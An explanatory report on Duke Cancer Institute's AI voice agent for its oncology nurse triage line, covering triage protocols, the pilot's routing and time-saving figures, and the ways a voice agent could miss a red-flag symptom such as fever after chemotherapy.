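# Duke Cancer Institute's AI voice agent for its nurse triage line

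## How a cancer centre's nurse triage line works

A nurse triage line is a phone line on which nurses judge how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Cancer centres run such lines because much cancer treatment has moved out of hospital wards, so patients are often at home when they start vomiting or develop a fever. In December 2026 Duke Cancer Institute, which has eight locations in North Carolina, said it would put an AI voice agent on its line, meaning software that can hold a spoken phone conversation and act on it. On a conventional line, people do everything from answering the call to writing the note in the patient's chart.

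### From the first answer to the chart

The person who answers a call may not be a nurse, so sorting can begin before a nurse hears from the caller. At the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, appointment office staff answer calls to medical oncology during working hours. Godby, Bentz and colleagues, in *Utilization of the medical oncology pager and call center*, counted an average of 6,464 such calls a month in 2022 and 2023, with about five minutes of talk in each. OncLive's *Digital Health and Process Improvements Enhance Community-Based Patient Care* describes a more scripted arrangement at a group of US community practices, where operators log each call on a dashboard, follow on-screen prompts and route the call according to how urgent the symptom is.

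The call opens with an intake, in which someone records who the caller is, why they are calling and what symptoms they have. For cancer patients the list of questions is long. *Remote Symptom Practice Guides for Adults on Cancer Treatments* (Stacey, 2024) includes a sample form with spaces for the type of cancer, the treatment, the date of the last dose, when the symptom began and whether anyone had warned the patient to expect it. The form also has room for other symptoms, recent contact with a virus, and every medicine the patient takes. The date of the last dose matters because the danger from an infection depends on how recently the patient had treatment.

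The UK Oncology Nursing Society (UKONS) *Oncology/Haemato-oncology 24-Hour Triage Toolkit* (2024), a manual for staff on 24-hour cancer helplines, sets out what the nurse does next. The nurse should speak to the patient, not only to a relative, and should treat it as a significant concern if the patient is too ill to come to the phone. If the patient has collapsed, cannot breathe properly, is bleeding heavily or has severe chest pain, the nurse cuts the questions short, takes contact details and gets the emergency services involved. Otherwise the nurse works through a list of symptoms, grades each one and acts on the worst grade.

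A nurse who knows the patient's circumstances may override the tool's recommendation to come in or stay at home, as long as the nurse records the reason. The nurse also considers how worried the caller sounds. If the nurse doubts that the caller can describe the problem or follow instructions, UKONS advises a face-to-face assessment.

The nurse then completes a log sheet, even for a question about a prescription. The nurse puts a copy in the patient's record and tells the treating team if the patient is coming in. Within 24 hours, someone reviews the sheet and checks what happened to the patient. Ireland's health service, the HSE, has moved this step to an electronic form. Its *Telephone Triage Assessment Form* shows a red, amber or green indicator once the nurse selects a follow-up category.

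Many callers don't reach a nurse straight away and wait for a callback. The practices in the OncLive article aimed to resolve symptom calls in under 90 minutes. A practice described in Oncology Nursing News' *Triage Care Management Tool Associated with 8% Hospital Avoidance* hoped to attend to all symptom calls within an hour. Both figures are targets rather than measured waiting times.

### Who calls, and why

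The most detailed count of ordinary calls is in *Examining Telephone Calls in Ambulatory Oncology* (2009), for which the nurse researcher Marie Flannery and her colleagues logged 5,283 calls to or from 1,486 people over four months at one US practice. That came to seven calls for every ten clinic appointments. People with more than one call accounted for 56% of the total, and 30% of calls had several reasons. In a later interview, Pirschel and Flannery put the average at 61.4 calls per working day and named the two main reasons as symptoms and requests for test results. Patients can now look up many results online, so those requests have probably fallen. Calls also peaked on Mondays and in the mornings, and Godby and colleagues found the same pattern at Mayo in 2023.

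Patients who call about symptoms often report more than one. In another of Flannery's studies, which University of Rochester Medical Center's *Study Reveals Reasons for Calls to Wilmot Cancer Center* summarises, 563 patients reported 2,378 symptoms in 1,229 calls, or nearly two per call. Pain was the most common symptom.

*SURC (Symptom and Urgent Review Clinic) in oncology practice* (Bartlett, Gumera and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons for contact at a nurse-run urgent clinic in Ballarat, Australia, between May 2020 and April 2023. Four in five of the clinic's episodes of care were phone calls. The table combines the paper's counts into broader groups.

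| Reason | Contacts | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up and planned review | 1,789 | check after first treatment cycle 862, shared-care review 421 |
| Symptoms | 1,403 | pain 379, rash 208, diarrhoea 191, nausea 184 |
| Medicines and treatment problems | 403 | prescriptions 229, teaching about medicines 133 |
| COVID-19 | 228 | general COVID queries 156 |
| Catheters, pumps and feeding tubes | 193 | central venous catheters 168 |
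| Appointments, tests and paperwork | 141 | radiology 74, appointment times 49, pathology forms 14 |

Nurses started much of the work in the first row themselves. Without it, symptoms make up about 59% of contacts, medicines and treatment problems 17%, and appointments, tests and paperwork 6%. These shares are rough because Bartlett and colleagues give two different totals for phone calls, 5,490 and 7,808, and the reasons they list add up to fewer than either. The clinic is also meant for urgent symptoms, so a centre that takes every kind of query on one number would see more refills and rescheduling. A centre's mix of calls limits how many it can divert from nurses without also diverting calls about symptoms.

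Nurses at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York rated 55% of night and weekend calls non-urgent, 25% urgent and 4% emergencies, according to the abstract *After Hours Telephone Triage program*. They handled 86% of the calls without a doctor.

Call volume can also rise sharply. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Oncology Workload* records 8,616 patient calls to the Nova Scotia Cancer Centre in the year to March 2021 and 13,843 the following year, a 61% increase.

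### The protocols, and one symptom sorted

Nurses on these lines work from written protocols. Canada has the pan-Canadian Oncology Symptom Triage and Remote Support (COSTaRS) guides, which Stacey's group maintains. The current version dates from October 2024 and covers 18 symptoms on two pages each. British helplines use the UKONS toolkit, now in its third edition, and the Ballarat nurses use an Australian adaptation of it. In the United States, the Oncology Nursing Society publishes *Telephone Triage for Oncology Nurses* (third edition, Hickey and Newton, 2018). The University of Colorado Cancer Center started from the society's guidelines when it structured its own phone triage, according to ACCC's *Implementing Telephone Triage Guidelines into Nursing Workflow* (2017).

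Diarrhoea is a good symptom to follow through, since the answers are mostly numbers. These are some of the questions in the COSTaRS guide, with the colour that each answer earns:

| Question | Green (mild) | Yellow (moderate) | Red (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra bowel movements a day | fewer than 4 | 4 to 6 | 7 or more |
| Waking at night to go | no | yes | |
| Fluids per day | 6 to 8 glasses | 1 to 5 glasses | sips |
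| Fever above 38 °C | no | | yes |
| Blood in the stool | | | yes |

A patient's overall rating is the most urgent colour given to any of their symptoms. A patient with two extra bowel movements and a temperature of 38.5 °C is rated red because of the fever, even though the diarrhoea is mild. For a green rating, the nurse goes over self-care and medicines. For yellow, the nurse does the same and tells the patient to get in touch again if nothing improves in 12 to 24 hours. A patient rated red needs immediate medical attention.

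UKONS uses nearly the same thresholds for diarrhoea, because both groups rely on the toxicity grades of the US National Cancer Institute. But it raises four to six extra bowel movements a day to red if the patient is taking, or has ever taken, an immune checkpoint inhibitor. These drugs remove restraints on the immune system so that it attacks the tumour, but they can also make it attack the bowel. An intake that misses the drug's name can therefore lead to the wrong colour even when every other answer is correct.

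UKONS also counts two amber symptoms as a red, because many patients who are getting seriously ill have several moderate symptoms rather than one alarming one. A caller who forgets to mention one of two amber symptoms gets a follow-up within 24 hours when they should have had an urgent assessment.

Some evidence suggests that phone support based on these guides helps patients. Stacey cites a 2022 randomised trial in which chemotherapy patients who got nursing support by phone, guided by COSTaRS, had milder symptoms and better quality of life than patients with usual care. The usual-care group didn't get these calls, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the guides rather than from the calls themselves.

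### Fever, and the two ways of being wrong

Fever during chemotherapy is the classic red-flag symptom, one that needs immediate clinical attention. Chemotherapy kills fast-dividing cells, including those in the bone marrow that make neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. When neutrophils run low (neutropenia), an infection a healthy body would contain can spread into the blood and become life-threatening within hours. Pus and swelling also depend partly on neutrophils, so fever may be the only warning.

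Stacey defines fever with neutropenia by both neutrophil count and temperature. The count must be below 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood, or below 1,000 and likely to drop to 500 or less within 48 hours. The oral temperature must reach 38.3 °C once or stay at 38.0 °C or more for at least an hour. Hospital staff should then start antibiotics within one hour of the patient arriving.

A nurse can't take a blood count over the phone, and the caller's last one may be days old, so the nurse has to rely mostly on the temperature the caller reports. Protocols differ on the threshold. Under UKONS's one-page chart, *Oncology/Haemato-oncology Triage Line Triage Assessment Tool, Version 3*, anyone who has had cancer drugs in the past six to eight weeks needs urgent assessment if their temperature is 37.5 °C or above or below 36.0 °C, or if they feel generally unwell at any temperature. University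 Hospitals Birmingham's *Acute Oncology Service (AOS)* page also tells patients to ring at 37.5 °C. A caller who has been at 38.1 °C for twenty minutes, with no recent low blood count and no other symptoms, needs urgent assessment under the UKONS tool. The Canadian guide classes the same caller as yellow, and the nurse asks them to ring back if the fever is still there after an hour.

Research offers little evidence on which threshold is better. *Approach to fever assessment in ambulatory cancer patients receiving chemotherapy* (Krzyzanowska, Walker-Dilks and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the evidence for a guideline and found very little on when, where and by whom fever in these patients should be assessed. The two thresholds probably differ because one group chose to be more cautious than the other.

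UKONS warns that patients who have taken painkillers or steroids may have an infection without an abnormal temperature, so nurses ask about recent tablets before they trust a normal reading.

The hour allowed for giving antibiotics starts only when the patient reaches care, so any wait for a callback adds to the delay before treatment. If a nurse returns a symptom call just within a 90-minute target, the patient has already waited longer than the hour the hospital then has to give antibiotics.

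Such calls are also rare. Bartlett and colleagues counted 18 contacts for fever in three years, compared with 379 for pain. The fever count probably understates the number of feverish patients, since local rules during the pandemic sent people with COVID-19 symptoms to the emergency department. Still, a line could mishandle several fever calls with little effect on its monthly averages.

Under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means treating a case as more urgent than it is. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that a triage method identifies as urgent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 callers need urgent care and the nurses identify 45 of them. Their sensitivity is 45 divided by 50, or 90%, and the other five callers are under-triaged. If the nurses also send to hospital 100 of the 950 callers who could have stayed at home, those 100 are over-triaged.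 A nurse who sent everybody to hospital would have 100% sensitivity, so sensitivity means little without the amount of over-triage.

Over-triage is much easier to count than under-triage, because over-triaged patients come in. In the pilot that UKONS cites for its tool, 70 of the 101 people whom nurses asked to come in needed treatment or admission, so the other 31 arguably didn't need the trip. These figures can't be used to calculate sensitivity without also knowing what happened to the callers who stayed at home.

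Nurses also differ in how urgent they rate calls. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* uses data from a general nurse line, not a cancer one. Nurses there rated the urgency of 143,970 calls and put 16.1% in the top category. A quarter of the nurses used that category for at most 11.5% of their calls, and another quarter for at least 19.5%. Some of this variation arises because nurses work different shifts and night calls tend to be more urgent. The rest presumably includes under-triage, over-triage or both, so the result of comparing software with a nurse depends on which nurse is chosen.

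None of these tools can help a patient who doesn't call. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* (2026) points out that a helpline depends on patients noticing that they are getting worse and deciding to call.

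## What Duke announced and what the pilot measured

On 3 December, the trade outlet Healthcare Dive published *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026), which reported that Duke was extending the agent to all eight locations after a pilot. The pilot had cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

A short article published the same day by a doctor who writes about medical AI gives more exact figures. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, names the agent as Sage, made by Ellipsis Health, and reports a fall from 75% to 26% and a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year. Yesil cites no source, but the file name of his article's picture is a shortened version of the Healthcare Dive headline. He was therefore probably summarising that report, and the two accounts shouldn't count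 as independent confirmation. He gives no dates for the rollout, and no site, length or number of calls for the pilot.

The headline result, a fall of 49 percentage points, is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the number of calls is missing. Even if the pilot had compared just 100 calls before the agent with 100 calls after, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. It is much less clear what the change consists of.

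### Where the calls went

Direct routing means sending a call straight to a triage nurse. According to Yesil's figures, it fell from 75 of every 100 calls before the pilot to 26 with the agent in place. That is a 65% drop, which fits "nearly two-thirds".

The starting figure is surprisingly high. If three-quarters of calls went straight to a nurse, Duke can't have done much sorting first. It might have achieved some of the 49 points without AI by having an operator ask callers why they were calling, as some community practices do.

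The 65% fall is in calls that go straight to a nurse, not in all the calls that nurses deal with. A call that the agent answers may still reach a nurse an hour later, with the intake already done. Out of every 1,000 calls, 750 went straight to a nurse before the pilot and 260 do now, so 490 calls that a nurse would have picked up start elsewhere. Some of those callers want to move an appointment and don't need a nurse, but others have a symptom and a nurse has to call them back. The table shows how many calls nurses would handle in total, assuming that the 250 calls that didn't go straight to a nurse before the pilot never reach one. The shares in the left-hand column are invented.

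| Share of the 490 calls that later reach a nurse | Calls nurses handle, per 1,000 | Fall from 750 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 65% |
| A quarter | about 383 | 49% |
| Half | 505 | 33% |
| All | 750 | 0% |

In the bottom row, nurses handle the same number of calls as before, even though direct routing has fallen by 65%. Nurses might still benefit, because a call goes faster when the patient's medicines and last dose are already on the screen. But the patient would get a callback instead of being put straight through to a nurse.

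Work has already shifted from one group of staff to another in this way in Duke's endocrinology division. The division was receiving hundreds of patient messages a week, many of them administrative, and they went first to doctors and other senior clinicians. It set up a nurse-led team to intercept them. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the health system's in-house innovation unit, this protected the clinicians' inboxes but shifted a substantial workload onto the triage nurses.

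Yesil describes the calls that the agent keeps away from nurses as non-clinical requests. If they all were, 49 of every 75 calls that nurses used to receive, about two in three, had no clinical content. That seems high. At the Ballarat clinic, symptoms made up about 59% of contacts, excluding planned follow-up. If a line with that mix sent 26% of its calls straight to nurses, at least 33 of every 59 symptom calls would first go somewhere else. Duke's line probably gets a larger share of administrative calls than Ballarat's urgent clinic, so its number is likely to be lower. It could be zero only if symptoms made up no more than 26% of Duke's calls.

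A breakdown of the diverted calls by reason and by whether a nurse eventually handled them would settle this.

### The 7,200 hours

The saving of 7,200 staff hours a year is a projection. It equals about 3.5 full-time posts, using the usual US figure of 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours). Spread evenly over eight locations, it is about 17 hours a week at each.

The number of calls needed to save 7,200 hours a year depends on how long each call takes, which is unknown for Duke. As an illustration, if the whole saving came from diverted calls and each would have taken five minutes of staff time, the agent would need to divert 86,400 calls a year. If it diverts 49 of every 100 calls, the line would need to receive about 176,000 a year. At ten minutes per call, the agent would need to divert 43,200 calls, and the line would need to receive about 88,000.

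For comparison, Mayo's medical oncology line gets about 78,000 calls a year. Duke's line would have to be more than twice as busy as Mayo's if calls take five minutes, but only slightly busier if they take ten. A call could plausibly take ten minutes, including the time the nurse spends looking up the chart and writing the note. So the projection is plausible for eight locations, but only if the calls are long or very numerous.

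The real figure could be higher or lower. "Triage staff" may include operators as well as nurses. The agent may also shorten the calls that still go to a nurse, which would add to the saving without diverting any calls. But nurses have to read what the agent has recorded and ring some patients back. If half of the diverted calls came back to a nurse and took as long as before, the saving from diversion would fall from 7,200 hours to 3,600. Yesil doesn't specify whether the projection allows for this.

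The projection presumably also assumes that the other locations resemble the pilot. If one of them already has a good operator and only 40% of its calls go straight to a nurse, lowering that share to 26% would divert 14 calls in every 100 instead of 49. The agent would then save less than a third as much time for the same number of calls.

### What the figures leave out

Direct routing could fall by 65% whether the agent recognised every feverish patient or missed several. To count missed urgent calls, someone has to review recordings of the calls the agent held back, or check which of those callers went to an emergency department over the next few days. Yesil likewise writes that "call reduction is not a proxy for safer clinical decisions". He advises health systems to track clinical outcomes and how accurately an agent escalates calls, meaning that it hands them to a person because they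 are urgent, unclear or outside its task.

The time to a callback is also missing, so the 26% direct routing figure doesn't show whether patients now reach a nurse sooner. A patient who used to wait twenty minutes on hold might now give the details at once and hear from a nurse ten minutes later, or those details might sit in a queue for two hours.

Abandoned calls could make the result look better than it is. If a patient hangs up on hearing a machine and Duke counts that call in the total, the share of calls routed directly to a nurse falls. The patient may then call back, go to the emergency department or stay at home, which are very different outcomes for someone with a fever. To distinguish these outcomes, Duke would need figures on hang-ups and on what happened to patients afterwards, including emergency visits and hospital admissions.

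The pilot also had no comparison group, so the before-and-after figure reflects everything that changed between the two periods, including the number and mix of calls. Growth in administrative calls would lower the share going to nurses even if nurses took as many calls as before, but it can't explain a fall this size. If 750 of 1,000 calls had gone directly to nurses before, the total would have to grow to almost 2,900 for those 750 to make up only 26%. The agent, or something else that Duke changed at the same time, almost certainly redirected calls. A comparison with human operators who asked the same questions would show how much of the fall depended on the software.

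### How Duke got here

Duke's connection with Ellipsis goes back to at least October 2024, when the technology services company NTT DATA (2024) announced that it was developing a new form of home care with Duke Health, the health system that includes the cancer institute. The plan combined a virtual agent from Ellipsis with monitoring devices, automation and a patient app, and kept medical staff in direct contact with patients. Emily Norboge, the cancer institute's chief research informatics officer, said the aim was to meet patients' needs "efficiently and cost-effectively". The partners planned to start by designing a clinical trial of the agent.

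Duke submitted that trial to the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, the following month, under the number NCT06682013. According to a copy of the entry at Syfrah (2024), Duke would recruit 36 patients and randomly assign each to a virtual or human agent, who would teach them over the phone to use devices for measuring weight, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen. On each of three days the patients would fill in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and on the last day they would also answer a survey about the experience. Duke Health's *Virtual agent feasibility in oncology patients (Health Monitoring for Lung Cancer Patients)* was open to adults with lung cancer who had appointments on at least three days in a row.

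Teaching someone to use a blood pressure cuff is a much narrower task than taking a call about an unknown symptom. The trial would also have excluded many of the people who call a triage line. Patients had to be able to look after themselves, be up and about for more than half of their waking hours, and speak English with native fluency. The investigators could also exclude anyone whose hearing, speech or thinking might cause problems. Even an excellent usability score would have been weak evidence of how well the agent handles a confused caller with a fever.

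The trial produced no score. The start date slipped from September 2025 in MediFind's copy of the entry to April 2026 in Syfrah's. Duke Health's page listed the study as open for enrolment, but Tundra Space's *Virtual Agent Feasibility in Oncology Patients (NTT Data)*, a later copy dated 29 May 2026, lists the trial as withdrawn, with zero enrolment. On ClinicalTrials.gov, "withdrawn" means a study stopped before its first participant joined. The entry gives no reason. Patients due in clinic on three consecutive days may have been hard to find, or Duke may have decided that the phone line was a better use for a voice agent, but both are guesses.

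Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager* reports that Ellipsis raised the money to bring Sage to more healthcare organisations, and that its website already listed Duke's health system as a client. Ellipsis has also connected Sage to symptom-assessment software from Clearstep. In November 2026, a month before the Duke news, it bought Kouper Health. Pennic (2026), in *Ellipsis Health Acquires Kouper Health to Unify Vocal Empathy*, presents the deal as a way to connect the voice agent to electronic health records. If Duke adopts either addition, the pilot's figures may describe an older version of the agent that answers calls at eight locations.

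Duke had also been automating the scheduling of new cancer patients. When a newly diagnosed patient contacts the cancer institute, a coordinator reads the patient's records and applies a set of rules to decide which doctor the patient should see and how soon. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) first planned to speed this up with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for breast cancer patients in Wake County. The tool that came into use is the Oncology Access Assistant, which the *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) lists among the year's main projects.

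The coordinator types in the patient's record number. The assistant collects 18 months of notes, scans, pathology reports and blood results, along with notes from other health systems, and gives them to a language model with the scheduling rules. The model returns a recommended doctor and time window, with the evidence for each. A coordinator reviews the recommendation before booking anything, whereas on a triage line the voice agent speaks directly to the patient.

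Duke also released more detail about how it tested the scheduling tool. Clinical leads worked out the right answers for 30 past cases, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that the assistant matched them on 29, or 97%. The one failure came from ambiguous wording about how recent a scan was. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%. Still, outsiders can see what the team tested and what went wrong, while Yesil's article gives no comparable information about the voice agent.

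The scheduling tool went live on 3 March 2026 and helped with 77 new patients in its first three weeks. It took 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a coordinator, and the institute estimates that it saved 15.74 hours in total. Subtracting 14 seconds from the midpoint of the manual time, 12.5 minutes, and multiplying by 77 gives the same figure. The estimate therefore leaves out the time coordinators spend reviewing the tool's answers, which the workflow requires. Three minutes of review per patient would reduce the saving to about 11.9 hours. If the 7,200 hours projected for the triage line were also calculated by multiplying calls by minutes, the time nurses spend checking the agent's notes would have to be subtracted from that figure too.

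## How the voice agent handles a call

According to Yesil, Duke's agent collects intake data and filters out non-clinical requests. Voice agents usually do this with a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, and a language model reads the text and chooses what to ask next. Other software may check the text for red-flag symptoms. A speech synthesiser reads each reply aloud. At the end, the agent writes a summary and transfers the call or puts it in a queue.

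Sage has at least a separate speech recogniser, NVIDIA's Riva Parakeet, according to an announcement by Ellipsis Health (2025). The announcement doesn't cover the later steps, so a typical voice-agent chain is the best guide to them.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a woman who had chemotherapy ten days ago calls the line to reschedule an appointment: "I need to move Thursday's appointment. I've had the chills since last night and I'd rather not drive." Chills can be the start of a fever, and neutrophils are often near their lowest about ten days after chemotherapy. Under the UKONS tool, she needs urgent assessment if she feels generally unwell, whatever her temperature, so the agent should get her to a nurse at once. Simply moving the appointment could make things worse, because the clinic may have planned to check her blood on Thursday.

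The clue could disappear as soon as the recogniser turns her speech into text. If it writes "kids" instead of "chills", the sentence still makes sense, and looking after the kids is a good reason to move an appointment. The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word among her 18 gives a rate of under 6%, whether the mistake is "kids" for "chills" or "a" for "the".

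Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether word error rate reflects the danger to patients. They took 298 patient utterances that commercial speech recognisers had transcribed with errors. Some came from 21 live calls in which an AI agent followed up cataract surgery, and the rest from 21 mock consultations with a family doctor. Two clinicians compared each transcript with what was actually said and judged whether the mistake would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Most mistakes made no difference, but word error rate predicted poorly which ones did. For example, changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" reverses the meaning but counts as only one wrong word.

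The researchers also tuned a language model to rate the mistakes, and it matched the clinicians' agreed ratings in 45 of 50 test cases. The model needs a correct transcript for comparison, so a hospital could use it to audit recorded calls but not to catch mistakes during a live call.

These results don't show how often recognisers make dangerous mistakes, because Ellis and colleagues left out every sentence the software transcribed perfectly. It is also hard to generalise from cataract patients to callers on a cancer line, who name drugs such as pembrolizumab and are sometimes hoarse from radiotherapy to the throat. Ellipsis Health says Parakeet helps Sage recognise complex medical terms, but gives no error rate for those terms or for accented or impaired speech.

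Speech recognition software can attach confidence scores to its transcription, and the agent can ask the caller to repeat anything with a low score. That won't help if "kids" gets a high score. A more dependable safeguard is to ask every caller, whatever they rang about, whether they feel feverish or unwell, because the woman then gets a second chance to mention the chills.

A voice agent may interrupt the caller before she mentions her chills. If she pauses for breath after "appointment", an agent that treats silence as the end of her turn will start offering dates. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice agents on 100 recordings of people making requests such as booking a flight. When the recording contained a pause, the agents completed only 33% to 56% of requests. It would help if the agent waited longer before replying and stopped talking when the caller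 resumed.

Next, the language model has to choose a question. The text it has to work from contains a request followed by a symptom. If it classes the call as scheduling, the obvious question is which day would suit her. HealthEdge's *How an AI-Powered Virtual Nurse is Helping Health Plans Scale Care Management*, a partner's marketing page, advertises that Sage can "calmly redirect conversations to stay focused on the goal of the call". That is useful when a patient strays from a questionnaire, but on a triage line the digression may be the most important thing the caller says.

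One safeguard is to run a separate symptom check on everything the caller says, however the language model classifies the call. Another company, Infermedica, sells an agent that gathers symptoms before a triage nurse takes over. *When AI picks up* (Orzechowski, 2025) explains that the agent combines generative AI with separate probabilistic reasoning, and says it can shorten nurses' calls by up to four minutes. A separate check makes the system less dependent on one model's interpretation of the call, but both programs may still be using the same faulty transcript.

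A symptom check can also fail even when the transcript is perfect. A rule that searches for "fever" or "temperature" won't find "chills". The woman also hasn't mentioned chemotherapy, so the agent must get the date of her last dose from her chart or ask her for it. For most people, a night of chills means a cold or flu, and an agent following a protocol written for the general public might reasonably tell her to rest.

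If the agent asks a caller for her temperature, she may answer "37.1, no, sorry, 38.1". Callers often correct themselves like this, and voice agents handle it badly. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the best agent completed 59% of requests that contained a self-correction, and the worst completed 18%. Duke's agent should therefore read the temperature back to the caller. If she has no thermometer, it should still put her through to a nurse.

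If the agent says it is sorry to hear about a caller's chills and offers her an appointment on Tuesday at ten, she may conclude that the chills don't matter. She may also talk over an instruction to go to hospital if she gets worse, so the agent's record could contain advice she never heard. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) describes a system that avoids this mismatch by treating only the audio it played as the history of the conversation.

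The summary can also omit the chills, even if the agent has asked about them. If the form has one box for the reason for calling, it might contain only "wants to move Thursday's appointment". A nurse who sees that in a list of forty summaries has no reason to open it. The summary should put any symptom at the top in the caller's own words, with a link to the recording.

Finally, the language model has to send the call somewhere by issuing a command to the phone system, and the command can be wrong even when the decision is right. Negi and colleagues audited a report on one voice agent that scored 82.5% for choosing the right software tool but got the whole command right only 33% of the time. They also found that only 13 of 91 evaluations of voice agents checked what the agent had actually done. On a triage line, the phone system should confirm that a nurse has picked up and raise an alarm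 if nobody does. If the agent can only queue the call, the woman should go to the top of the list, ahead of callers with a 90-minute target.

Small losses at each step add up. If transcription, the choice of question, the symptom check, the summary and the transfer each preserved the clue 98% of the time, and failed independently, the clue would survive all five about 90% of the time. About one such caller in ten would then not reach a nurse in time.

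Asking every caller about fever would catch many of them, but it would also send more calls to nurses. Duke's agent may already ask. If it doesn't, and one in ten of the callers it doesn't currently send directly to a nurse answered yes, the share sent directly would rise from 26% to about 33%. That would make the pilot's headline figure look worse, but the line would probably be safer.

### Models that work on speech directly

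Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, without converting it to text. They can therefore respond to a cough or a shaking voice, which a transcript usually leaves out. Such models can also be full-duplex, which the survey *Voice Agents* (2026) explains as taking in the caller's audio while the agent is speaking and deciding whether to continue, stop or give way. The survey cites a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice for one system, close to the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

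A chain is easier to inspect because hospital staff can read the recogniser's transcript, see how the language model responded to it and apply fixed rules to the text. A direct model needs a separate transcript for these checks, and that transcript may not match what the model responded to.

Lin and colleagues compared five direct models with a chain of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, its GPT-4o language model and a synthesiser. The table gives their results for the chain and three of the direct models. A request counted as complete only if the agent used exactly the right tools with the right details.

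| Agent | Requests completed | Replied | Started before the caller finished | Delay before the useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 13.5% | 6.9 seconds |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 19.2% | 4.3 seconds |
| Ultravox | 41% | 96% | 47.9% | 8.4 seconds |
| Chain | 45% | 100% | 33.0% | 10.1 seconds |

Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest but gave no reply to 22 of the 100 recordings, which on a triage line would leave a sick caller in silence. The chain always replied, but took more than twice as long and spoke too early in a third of cases. Ultravox often filled the gap with phrases such as "let me check on that" and talked over almost half of the speakers.

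These scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do in December 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the recordings came from only 12 people, none of whom was making a medical call. With 100 recordings, the gap between 41% and 45% could easily be chance. The trade-off between speed and interruption will probably remain after the scores are out of date, because any agent that waits for a breathless caller to finish will also reply more slowly to everyone else.

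Chains can be faster than this one. Negi and colleagues cite a streaming chain, in which each program starts work before the previous one has finished, that began speaking after 755 milliseconds. They also cite a technique that predicts when a caller is about to stop talking, so that the agent can start preparing its reply. It cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds but needed 28% more of this advance computation.

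Companies advertise even shorter delays. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reports a delay of 278 milliseconds for a rival healthcare agent. Such figures are hard to compare because one company may measure the delay to the first sound and another the delay to the first useful sentence. Ellipsis calls Sage's delay "ultra-low" but gives no figure.

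### Detecting distress from the voice

Ellipsis Health says that Sage analyses vocal cues during the call to assess the patient's emotions, and adapts its responses accordingly. Software of this kind typically measures features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and looks for patterns learned from labelled recordings. It can run alongside a speech recogniser, so Sage may use both the transcript and some of the information that the transcript leaves out.

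Ellipsis says it trained Sage on more than 3 million clinical conversations. In his report on the Kouper purchase, Pennic adds that the conversations had clinical labels and that Sage looks for distress, mental strain and worsening mental health. HealthEdge says Sage looks for irritation, sadness and confusion.

None of them says what the labels were. A label might be a patient's score on a depression questionnaire, a nurse's note or a listener's guess at the patient's mood, and software would learn something different from each. The total number of conversations matters much less for Duke than how many involved cancer patients and how many began with a patient calling for help.

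The claims also lack an accuracy figure. A convincing test would use callers whose recordings weren't used to train the software. They would complete an established questionnaire, such as the nine-question PHQ-9 for depression, or talk to a clinician who didn't know the software's result. The published results would have to include false alarms as well as sensitivity.

Software that passed such a test might still be useless for finding infections, because the woman with chills might sound cheerful, especially if she thinks she has a cold. The safe way to use vocal cues would be to let them raise a call's urgency but never lower it.

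### What Sage can do, and what runs at Duke

Most of the work that Ellipsis and its partners describe for Sage is making outbound calls. The clearest account is Greenspace Health's *How to Complete Assessments with Your Patients using Sage (Voice Assessments)*, a help page for clinics that use the company's mental health questionnaires. Sage rings patients between 8.30 am and 7.30 pm, checks who they are, asks the questions and records the answers. It speaks only English and doesn't take incoming calls, so patients who ring back get a recorded message.

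Duke's line takes incoming calls, so Duke must be running Sage in a different form. The restriction to outgoing calls probably belongs to Greenspace's early version and not to the technology, but it makes experience with that version less relevant to Duke. When Sage calls someone with a questionnaire, the recipient and subject are set in advance. On a triage line, the caller chooses the subject and may be the patient's husband or daughter. Negi and colleagues point out that identifying a speaker doesn't establish whether that person may give instructions or receive private information.

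The two settings also need different plans for emergencies. Sage begins Greenspace's calls with a notice about the 988 suicide and crisis line. If a patient talks about self-harm, it should acknowledge their feelings and try to calm the situation. Greenspace Health doesn't mention a live transfer to a person. A cancer line must have one because a patient with chills needs someone who can arrange treatment.

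The link with Clearstep's software, which Ellipsis announced in April 2026, brings Sage closer to triage. More than 300 hospitals use Clearstep's protocols, according to Ellipsis Health. Sage can ask patients how they feel and, "when appropriate", move into Clearstep's structured questions without ending the conversation. If "appropriate" means only when a caller asks about a symptom, the woman in the invented call, who asks about an appointment, never gets those questions. The announcement doesn't mention cancer, so Duke would need to check that the protocols treat chills after chemotherapy differently from chills in anyone else.

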